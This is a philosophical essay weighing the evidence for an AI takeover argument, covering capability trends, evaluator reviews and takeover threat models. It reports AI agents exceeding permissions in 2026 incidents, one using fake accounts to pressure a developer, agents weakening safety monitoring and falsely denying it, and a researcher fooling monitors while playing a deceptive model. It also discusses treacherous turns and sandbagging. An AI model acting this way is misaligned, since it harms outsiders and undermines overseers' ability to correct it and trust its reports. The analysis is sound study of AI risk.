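In 2007 Nordmann used AI as one of his examples of speculation without evidence. He quoted Nick Bostrom's claim that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom added that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI involved "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that it was "therefore important to consider the alternative possibility". Nordmann took this to mean that if we can't be sure something is impossible, "this is sufficient reason to take its possibility seriously". He objected that Bostrom was inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty instead of looking for better information about the research under way.

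The gloss is a little unfair, because Bostrom did not say that the two possibilities were equally likely, and he asked only that people consider one of them. But he gives no reason in the passage to expect human-level AI by 2050. The progress of AI since then doesn't justify the inference, because a badly supported guess can come true. It does, however, let people now examine what engineers have built, as Nordmann wanted.

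### The argument in four steps

Human-level AI would not amount to a takeover. The usual argument for expecting one needs four things to happen:

1. Developers build very capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.
2. Some of these agents pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
3. People fail to notice this, or notice and fail to correct it.
4. The agents can gain lasting control over humanity's future, and do.

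The philosophers Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reconstruct the argument more formally from two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to pursue certain other goals, such as improving itself. Vold and Harris add the premise that someone could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and that people might then be unable to control it. They conclude that people could build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

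That conclusion is only about what is possible, and Vold and Harris say they do not aim to assign probabilities. Someone could accept all their premises and still think a takeover extremely unlikely. The argument describes a mechanism, which makes it better than the bare possibilities that Hansson criticised, but anyone who wants to act on it has to ask how likely each step is.

The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the probability of a step if the earlier steps have happened, so the last column is their product.

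| What people have established | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Every step in the top row except the last has a probability of at least 50%, but the takeover has a probability of only 4%. Proving that developers will build very capable agents would raise this only to 5%. Someone who has established three of the steps still has to argue for the fourth.

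People can easily misuse the calculation to get a lower or higher result. Few could justify choosing 0.5 over 0.25 as the probability of a step nobody has seen. Halving each of the last three numbers in the top row lowers the result to 0.5%, and doubling them raises it to 32%.

People can also go wrong by estimating each step separately. Suppose future agents are equally likely to be skilled or clumsy deceivers. People fail to catch the skilled ones 90% of the time, and those agents then have a 40% chance of gaining control. People fail to catch the clumsy ones 10% of the time, and those never gain control. The averages for steps 3 and 4 are 0.5 and 0.2, as in the table. But the chance of both happening is 0.18, not 0.10, because the agents that escape notice are mostly the ones that could take control. The probability of a takeover is then about 7% instead of 4%.

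### What the academic literature offers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis and colleagues examine how well academic papers support scenarios of this kind. They cite Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening the conditional and ask which assumptions make an uncontrollable AI seem plausible. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they excluded 78 papers based on their abstracts and 29 after reading them in full, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

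Bareis and colleagues found a fragmented literature with many bold and poorly supported claims. A considerable share of the papers tied the loss of control over AI to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expected AI to develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Papers that moved from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, rarely defined it. Bareis and colleagues concluded that AGI in these papers was more a mindset than a theory.

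Calculations were very common. One paper gave a 5% probability to AGI within the next few years, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Almost no paper discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics on which AI development depends. Bareis and colleagues mention the philosopher David Thorstad as an exception, because he argued that growth in AI capabilities would run into limits on resources and hardware.

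These criticisms are fair, and the last is the most important. A forecast that ignores what AI development depends on has the same fault Nordmann found in the exponential curves. The criticism about consciousness matters less to the argument, since none of the four steps requires an agent to be conscious. Vold and Harris complain that films have misrepresented the issue by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy people.

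The sample also limits what the review can show. Bareis and colleagues admit that the two databases do not cover all publications or, it seems, all scientific views. They included only English-language papers that focused on existential risk, which would leave out a technical study of deceptive behaviour in AI systems unless it discussed extinction or catastrophe. They also excluded preprints and company reports, which contain much of the evidence about current systems. The review came out in January 2026, but its sample ends in September 2024, before most of that evidence existed. They report their findings with words like "many" and "almost no", so readers cannot tell how common each fault was.

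They nevertheless conclude that these futures are speculative worries, not plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. A literature review cannot establish this. Even if many authors argued badly for a conclusion, it might have better support elsewhere. They also advise people who speculate about AI to connect their premises to evidence about the present, and a reader can apply that advice directly to the four steps.

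### Two senses of "intelligence"

One philosophical objection would make much of the evidence irrelevant if it succeeded. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two don't combine into a valid argument.

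Müller and Cannon consider using one sense of "intelligence" throughout and find a problem either way. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, as humans do, and might reject a bad one. A purely instrumental system might be like a chess program, which plays better than any human but cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, the program would have to work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can work this out would not also consider whether winning is worth it.

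Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system could ask this question and still keep its goal. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers protecting ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. Instrumental intelligence is therefore enough for both premises. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would move any sufficiently intelligent mind. If there are, the system might change its goal.

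His reply works for an idealised system with one fixed goal. It is less clear that it describes actual AI agents, which may have no single goal by which they judge everything else. Still, the four-step argument requires only that some capable agents act on the wrong goals, not that *any* goal can go with great intelligence. Müller and Cannon support their view by observing that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But doing this only sometimes is not enough to make a powerful agent safe, and many intelligent people do things they know are wrong.

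Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant and perhaps catastrophic damage, and they say existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

They were right to look for an ambiguity, though, and the four-step argument has its own in the words "very capable". If these describe agents that people already use, step 1 is certain but step 4 is extremely unlikely. If they describe agents that could outwit and overpower human institutions, step 4 is more plausible but step 1 is a forecast. Combining the certainty of the first reading with the danger of the second makes the risk look larger than it is.

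### How capable AI agents are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability partly by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer each year.

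The measure has weaknesses. A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the tasks of that length. When METR (2026) updated an earlier version in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR added longer tasks for the November update, but according to its title, capabilities are getting harder to measure.

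More importantly, the tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of an MIT Technology Review article, describes some tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent trying to take control from people would need judgement at least as much as programming skill, since it would have to predict what people would do and adapt when its plans failed.

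Progress itself has sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. The investigators found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably most of the reason why the faster pace had continued. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's range for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.)

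Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reasons from this figure as follows:

1. Overall progress has doubled in speed.
2. Computing power also contributes to progress and has not sped up in the same way, so improvements in algorithms must be arriving roughly two to three times as fast as before.
3. Finding such improvements takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter about equally, the labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
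4. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up in labour may now be about tenfold.
5. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Only the first line is a measurement, and it comes from an internal Anthropic index. The square in line 3 comes from a simple economic model, and line 5 assumes that no obstacle will slow the process. The result is also sensitive to the starting figure. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, squaring that gives a speed-up of about 1.7. Cotra finds some support for her estimate in informal reports by Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

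Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because an outside organisation saw the data, the acceleration is fairly well supported by the standards of this debate, but its size is uncertain and any claim that it will continue is a forecast.

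### What agents have done without permission

Evidence for the second step used to come mainly from thought experiments and from tests that researchers had built to provoke misbehaviour. By autumn 2026, AI developers were reporting harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one case in detail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one of these actions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure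 a software developer.

Anthropic had already disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI made similar disclosures, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The same month, ABC News reported on two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

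These cases show that capable agents sometimes do what their developers did not intend, even when it harms outsiders, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The nine runs out of 43 (21%) came from a hacking task with the safeguards off. Four incidents is a tiny fraction of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later searched, but in many of those the model probably had no internet access.

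The cases also don't support the version of step 2 that the takeover argument needs. In the hacking exercises, people gave the models a goal, and the problem was mostly how the models pursued it. A takeover seems to require an agent that pursues an unintended goal over a long period, and none of these reports establishes that such an agent exists.

Supporters of the argument can reply that the distinction between bad means and bad goals matters less than it seems. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent with a harmless goal could seek resources or resist correction to finish its task. The incidents give this reply some support. They are also relevant to Müller and Cannon's question about chess programs, because these agents went beyond the exercise they had been set without abandoning it. But an agent that oversteps during a test and stops when the test ends is very different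 from one that plans for years.

### Whether people notice

The same disclosures are evidence against step 3, at least in its permanent form, because people found the incidents and published them, though this took time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. That search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then ran the search of 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as severe.

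The delay of about seven months did limited damage because the agent was not trying to keep anything going. The same delay would be more serious with an agent that used the time to copy itself or weaken its monitoring. One of OpenAI's agents also falsely denied having weakened the monitoring. A false denial makes an agent's account of its behaviour less useful to the people checking it, even though it doesn't prove a plan to deceive.

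METR's June progress report (2026) described a more direct test, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring, since they would have to do their planning where the monitors could read it. This is reassuring only as long as models need to reason in writing to plan something so difficult, and that writing reflects what they are doing.

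Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training might have improved, or they might have detected that they were being tested. In that case, a better score makes people more confident in a model that is no safer outside the test. Neither explanation shows that people can no longer correct AI systems. The institute no longer leaves the internet connected by default, and companies can still retrain or withdraw a model.

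### Whether agents could take lasting control

No AI agent has come close to gaining lasting control over humanity's future. The best recent evidence about how close they are comes from arguments that present models are safe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued separately that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment (goals or tendencies that developers did not want) was very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that people were likely to prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Each claim roughly denies one step of the takeover argument. If all of them were reliable, one could fail and the others would still hold.

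METR was less confident about most of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based this fairly lightweight review on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

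This weakens the reassurance considerably. If three independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%, but if only one can be relied on, the chance of having no protection is 10%. Limited capability is also the safeguard most likely to disappear, since METR's other work shows capabilities growing quickly. A finding of low risk for models from July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the risk from models from July 2027.

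Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. That threshold concerns how fast capabilities may grow, so crossing it is evidence about how long step 4 will stay out of reach, but not that any agent wants control or could get it.

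URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises a METR pilot study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary, agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal "rogue deployments", in which they would run without their developers' knowledge or permission. That would be a serious incident, but a long way from a takeover. People could look for the agents, cut off their computers and warn other companies. To gain lasting control, the agents would have to survive these responses, obtain money and computing power, and eventually prevent governments from acting against them. People can describe how agents might do these things, but nobody has seen an agent succeed.

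### A sceptic's case, one year later

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared the takeover argument with the evidence available on 30 November 2025. He said the argument requires sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people cannot fix, and concluded that nobody had observed any of them. He also argued that talk of existential risk distracts from surveillance and the concentration of power, a version of the complaint that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

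His strict conclusion still largely holds, since nobody has shown that an AI system can keep improving itself without people or that misalignment is impossible to correct. But several of his supporting claims look much weaker a year later.

| El Louadi's claim in 2025 | Evidence by November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Human researchers originate every major advance, and AI shows no sign of accelerating its own development | AI probably accounts for most of the continued acceleration at Anthropic, but by speeding up research that people still take part in |
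| Current systems are narrow and lack autonomous strategic awareness | Agents complete some software tasks that take a person more than a day, but do worse on tasks that need judgement |
| Models show excessive deference to people | Agents have repeatedly exceeded their permissions and harmed outsiders |
| Standard techniques have made catastrophic failures much rarer | METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |

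One of his arguments was already weak. He noted that annual spending on AI research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, and its growth has sped up, from doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 to doubling every 3.6 months.

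El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. That would be reasonable if the danger could have appeared at any time during those years, but no computer in 1985 could have done a day's programming or broken into a company's systems by itself. The absence of an intelligence explosion then is almost no evidence about machines that can do these things. Only the last few years count as a test, and they are too short a period to provide much evidence about what still more capable agents will do.

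### Observed, extrapolated and imagined

The evidence divides within the steps as well as between them.

| Step | Observed | Extrapolated | Still imagined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Very capable agents | Long software tasks, and faster AI research | The same growth continuing and spreading to judgement | Agents that outperform human institutions |
| 2. Unintended goals | Unsanctioned actions while pursuing assigned tasks | More of these actions, with larger effects, as agents do more work | An agent that pursues its own goal for years |
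| 3. Failure to notice or correct | Incidents found months late, and a false denial | Tests becoming less informative as models recognise them | A lasting failure to correct a dangerous agent |
| 4. Lasting control | Nothing | Rogue deployments that people could still stop | The takeover itself |

Researchers can now inspect much of the first step and parts of the second and third, which Nordmann wanted people to do before acting on a forecast. That makes the takeover scenario much less speculative than Bostrom's remark about 2050 was when Nordmann read it. But nobody has a model comparable to a climate model that shows how an agent could go from overstepping the limits of a test to controlling a civilisation, so estimates of the fourth step still rest mostly on argument.

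## What each defence permits in the study of AI takeover

The evidence about AI takeover is good enough for some purposes but not others. People can use the scenario as a thought experiment to find out what they value, or study it as something that might happen. They can also prioritise it by spending money or effort on it that would otherwise go to other problems, or base policy on it by asking companies or governments to act differently.

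Each use needs its own support. A takeover scenario needn't be at all probable to serve as a thought experiment, but studying it requires some prospect of learning from the work. Giving takeover priority requires comparing that work with what the same people could achieve on another problem. Policy requires evidence about a particular remedy, and a remedy that imposes little burden may need less support than priority does. For example, a government could require AI companies to report every case in which an agent exceeds its permissions, without deciding that takeover matters more than algorithmic bias. People foreshorten the conditional when they move to a more demanding use without the extra support it needs.

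### A takeover that goes well

Suppose AI systems take lasting control and govern well. For centuries people are healthier and richer than before, and just as free in their daily lives, but their decisions can never again change where civilisation is going. Anyone who thinks these people have lost something important seems to value human control for its own sake, not only for its results.

As with the experience machine, other motives can influence people's judgements. Someone may object only because they doubt that the systems would keep governing well. One check is to imagine people who have lived under the systems for generations and could take back control only by accepting more poverty and disease. Someone who thinks these people should leave the systems in charge may value human control less than they first thought.

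Another variation replaces the AI systems with a small group of humans who govern equally well and whom nobody can ever remove. If you object to them just as strongly, you probably care more about self-government than about which species is in charge. That concern applies today, because most people have hardly any influence over how AI develops. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains that the technology community treats human interests as compatible when they often conflict. The same complaint applies to "human control" of AI, which could mean control by a few governments and companies.

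These questions are worth asking however likely a takeover is. Nordmann allowed thought experiments of this kind, and some of the harshest recent critics come close to agreeing. Grba accepts that fictional AI can provide metaphors for philosophical thought experiments, though not valid foresight. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, compares much early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, but concedes that it clarified questions of control and ethics that later informed more grounded policy work.

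### Study and priority

Roache's argument supports studying takeover as a possible event because the stakes are very high, the probability does not look negligible, and researchers can now examine agents that exceed their permissions. Giving takeover priority is harder to justify because that depends on how much the research would achieve.

Suppose a takeover has a 4% probability and, taking the worst case, would kill all eight billion people. Nobody has measured what fraction of this risk a research programme would remove. If it removed one ten-thousandth, it would save 32,000 lives in expectation, and a health programme that saved 50,000 lives for the same money would be the better choice. If it removed one thousandth, it would save 320,000 lives in expectation and be much better than the health programme.

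Some people try to settle the comparison by counting future generations. If a takeover would also prevent a trillion future lives, the less effective version of the research would save about four million lives in expectation. It would then save more lives than the health programme even if it were fifty times less effective. Grba objects that this reasoning lets enormous potential gains justify gambling on extremely low probabilities, and that expected value is hard to apply rigorously when people know so little about the probabilities. The objection is strong here because the result depends almost entirely on the figure of a trillion. Anyone who relies on that figure should also ask whether saving lives now would have large effects on the future.

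The best evidence of tractability comes from modest technical work. When a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, the exercise exposed a gap in the monitoring and suggested how to close it. The UK AI Security Institute stopped leaving internet access on by default after one of its tests went wrong. Comparable results from philosophical work on what a superintelligence would want are harder to name. Roache's argument therefore gives funders a better reason to prioritise testing and monitoring than to prioritise all research on takeover.

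### Remedies for now

Precaution can justify a policy only if its supporters specify a mechanism, there is no equally good counter-argument, and the remedy is proportionate. The four-step argument provides a mechanism, though its last step is still mostly imagined. Whether there is an equally good counter-argument depends on the remedy.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether to pause AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he expects such AI to bring great benefits in medicine and in reducing poverty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international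 slowdown. Companies would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Amodei's reasons are a serious argument against a worldwide halt, since a halt could also cause deaths and might leave less careful developers in the lead. They don't apply to monitoring agents more closely or disconnecting a test from the internet, and on present evidence, precaution justifies measures like these much more clearly than a halt.

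Grba's example of a bad remedy is Bostrom's proposal for protecting civilisation from dangerous inventions. As Grba describes it, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would help monitor the recordings, and officers could order drones or police to intervene. Grba worries that the idea could inspire authoritarian governments. It would also be a strange precaution against AI takeover, because it would create much of the surveillance and enforcement system that an AI could use to take control.

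The argument from early design works only if people can do something useful before they know exactly what will go wrong. Developers are still choosing how to train their agents and whether monitors can read the agents' planning. Nobody could correct a successful takeover. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see the edge, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

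Nobody knows how an agent capable of taking control would work, so a safeguard designed for today's models might not work on it. Measures that keep options open are less vulnerable to this problem. The 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest one such tool in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Collingridge would probably have approved, because such a tool makes a technology easier to correct without requiring anyone to predict what will go wrong.

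### Nordmann's funding test

Nordmann thought one sign of a reasonable extrapolation was that it underpins currently funded research. He had in mind biomedical research that treats human cells as factories whose machinery breaks and can be repaired. A critic of life extension can question the picture of the human body that guides this research now, without deciding whether tiny robots will ever repair cells.

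Automated AI research passes this test. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ethicists who question that aim are therefore criticising a plan OpenAI has stated rather than a future they invented. They can ask who would check an automated researcher's work, how much of it people would still understand, and why anyone should want AI research to go faster.

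Passing the test shows much less about takeover. Funding a project is not evidence that it will succeed. Governments have recently funded cold fusion research, for example, which doesn't show that anyone can build a working reactor. OpenAI is also paying for a system that does research, not one that seizes power. Getting from one to the other still requires arguing for the remaining three steps of the takeover argument.

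Taken literally, the test is also too easy to pass, because anyone with enough money could make a scenario they believe in count as a reasonable extrapolation by paying for research on it. Takeover scenarios underwrite a good deal of safety research because people who worry about takeover pay for it. Grba reports that Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the effective altruism movement, gave about $413 million in grants for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024.

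A better version of the test would ask whether anyone is paying to build the technology that would cause the harm. Even then, the test would only identify visions that people should question, as Nordmann intended, not forecasts they should believe.

### If good behaviour may be a ruse

Anyone who studies takeover as a possible event should be able to say what would count against it. Danaher argued in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that Bostrom's version of the danger makes this difficult. He compared Bostrom to sceptical theists, who defend belief in God against the problem of evil.

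Critics of theism point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They infer that it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the inference, saying that humans know too little to judge what reasons God might have, so suffering that looks pointless may be necessary for some greater good.

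Danaher finds the same pattern in the debate about AI:

1. Critics of the takeover argument suggest testing an AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times.
2. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent system with harmful goals would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He calls the change a treacherous turn.
3. Such a system might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities.
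4. So neither good behaviour nor apparent weakness shows that a system is safe.

If any suffering may serve a hidden good, as sceptical theism holds, a believer who finds a child bleeding in the woods seems to have no way of knowing whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may raise a similar problem, because existing systems such as Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could already be hiding their intelligence.

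Danaher sees two possible conclusions. If it is absurd to suspect Watson, the reasoning behind the suspicion is flawed, and engineers should keep relying on the careful testing that has served them well. If the reasoning is sound, people should worry even more than Bostrom does and shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He asks people in the debate to settle what standard a claim about a superintelligence must meet, since at present a mere possibility can carry great weight. In a note he says that an infinitesimal probability of existential disaster isn't worth taking seriously, but that a probability of 5% or 10% may be.

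The demand to shut everything down because Watson might be pretending is a mere possibility argument, and Hansson's reasons for rejecting such arguments apply to it. The problem with testing is more serious. Westover writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

One reply is that good behaviour counts as evidence as long as deceptive agents sometimes slip. Suppose an honest agent passes a certain kind of test 99% of the time and a deceptive one 90%. Someone who initially sees a 10% chance that an agent is deceptive should lower it to under 2% after the agent passes 20 independent tests of this kind. If deceptive agents never slipped, the same 20 passes would give no reassurance.

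Researchers can estimate how often deceivers slip up by planting a deceiver and seeing whether the monitors catch it, which is roughly what METR did at Anthropic. The estimate will be imperfect because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so 20 passes may provide far less evidence than 20 independent ones would. A human playing a deceptive model may also be better or worse at deception than an actual deceptive model.

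The rules of probability also limit how far anyone can discount good behaviour. If an agent's misbehaviour in a test would raise the probability of a takeover, its good behaviour in that test must lower it, if only slightly. So nobody can cite the incidents of 2026 as evidence for the takeover argument and then treat a long clean record as no evidence against it.

Danaher suggests that scepticism may be more reasonable about AI than about God. If God made everything, everything in the world is some evidence of what God intends, whereas testers see only what an AI system does in a contrived environment. But engineers can experiment on an AI system, as theologians cannot with God, and this seems more useful than having a great deal to observe. Engineers can copy the system, run it again under different conditions, change its training and look inside it.

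Engineers also see a series of systems. Clumsy deceivers should appear before expert ones, unless skill at deception arrives all at once. Bostrom allows only a brief moment between a system's realising that it should deceive people and its hiding that realisation. That may be right about a superintelligent system, but current agents still do things their developers can catch. Someone who accepts the takeover argument should therefore lower their estimate of the risk if monitors keep catching planted deceivers as models improve, and if unauthorised actions become rarer in ordinary use as well as in tests.

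### Human frailty and checkpoints

Two other arguments accept that AI could be dangerous but deny that takeover needs much attention. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct both from the popular press. They state the argument from human frailty roughly like this:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only because people are careless, ignorant, selfish or limited in some other way.
2. So people can reduce the threat by dealing with those failings.
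3. They have good reasons to do so anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on takeover scenarios.

Some of the incidents of 2026 fit the first line, since a more careful setup would have kept Anthropic's models off the real internet.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the first line is always true. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could call this a collective failing, but the advice to reduce human frailty is uninformative if every accident with a technology counts as frailty. Someone may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Swoboda and colleagues add that people might get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence, and might be unable to overcome their failings well enough. They accept that addressing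 familiar human limitations would reduce many serious risks, but find no convincing case for neglecting the scenarios.

This assessment seems right. The argument still helps in choosing a remedy, because a measure that people have other reasons to adopt is a better choice than one that is useful only if a takeover threatens. For example, securing test environments would be worthwhile even if AI systems could never take over.

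According to the checkpoints argument, people would have to make a series of mistakes before a superintelligence could destroy them. They would have to build it, give up control of the chips and energy it needs, automate the economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at each point. Steven Pinker, for example, advised against building a malevolent and all-powerful computer at all.

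Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence would by definition far exceed people in nearly every domain, including persuasion and planning. They think it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They consider the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. New abilities have appeared unexpectedly in AI models, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

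Their dismissal of the later checkpoints depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If it means an agent that can outdo people at everything that matters, no checkpoint could work, and no evidence about real agents is relevant. That is close to the move Danaher criticised. But an agent could be very dangerous without meeting this definition, and people could still cut off its computers or its money. So the later checkpoints are more useful the longer AI spends at this intermediate stage, but rapid automation of AI research could make that stage short.

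### Whom the scenario serves

However likely a takeover is, critics also object to the effects of powerful people repeatedly talking about one. O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn about superintelligence while racing to build it make themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that calls for enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Grba says that leading companies often argue that only they should have a licence to develop the most advanced AI, because others might not do it safely. He adds that the companies' secrecy prevents outsiders from properly testing their work while it is under way.

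Executives' interest in the outcome reduces the weight of their testimony, especially when they recommend rules that would protect their own companies. It doesn't refute the takeover argument, because an interested party can still be right. Evidence from outside evaluators is better, though Anthropic's redactions show how much outsiders may depend on a company's cooperation.

The critics also argue that such scenarios influence what people build. In O'Sullivan's account, investors put money into advanced AI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and other approaches to AI lose support, so that "the future narrows to match the prediction". Grba similarly warns that unfounded predictions may become "pre-emptions that shape our reality", but neither critic measures the effect.

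Amodei's history of his own company supports them more than they might expect. He writes that his view of AI's risks, and of how much they depend on its builders' choices, led to the founding of Anthropic. The plan was to build AI carefully and put pressure on competitors to do the same. He admits that this creates a tension, because a company has more influence if it is in the lead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". So concern about dangerous AI helped to create one of the companies whose agents now provide evidence of the danger. Other companies might have made the same progress without Anthropic, and with less care. Still, anyone who uses Roache's argument to give takeover priority has to count this kind of effect as a possible drawback.

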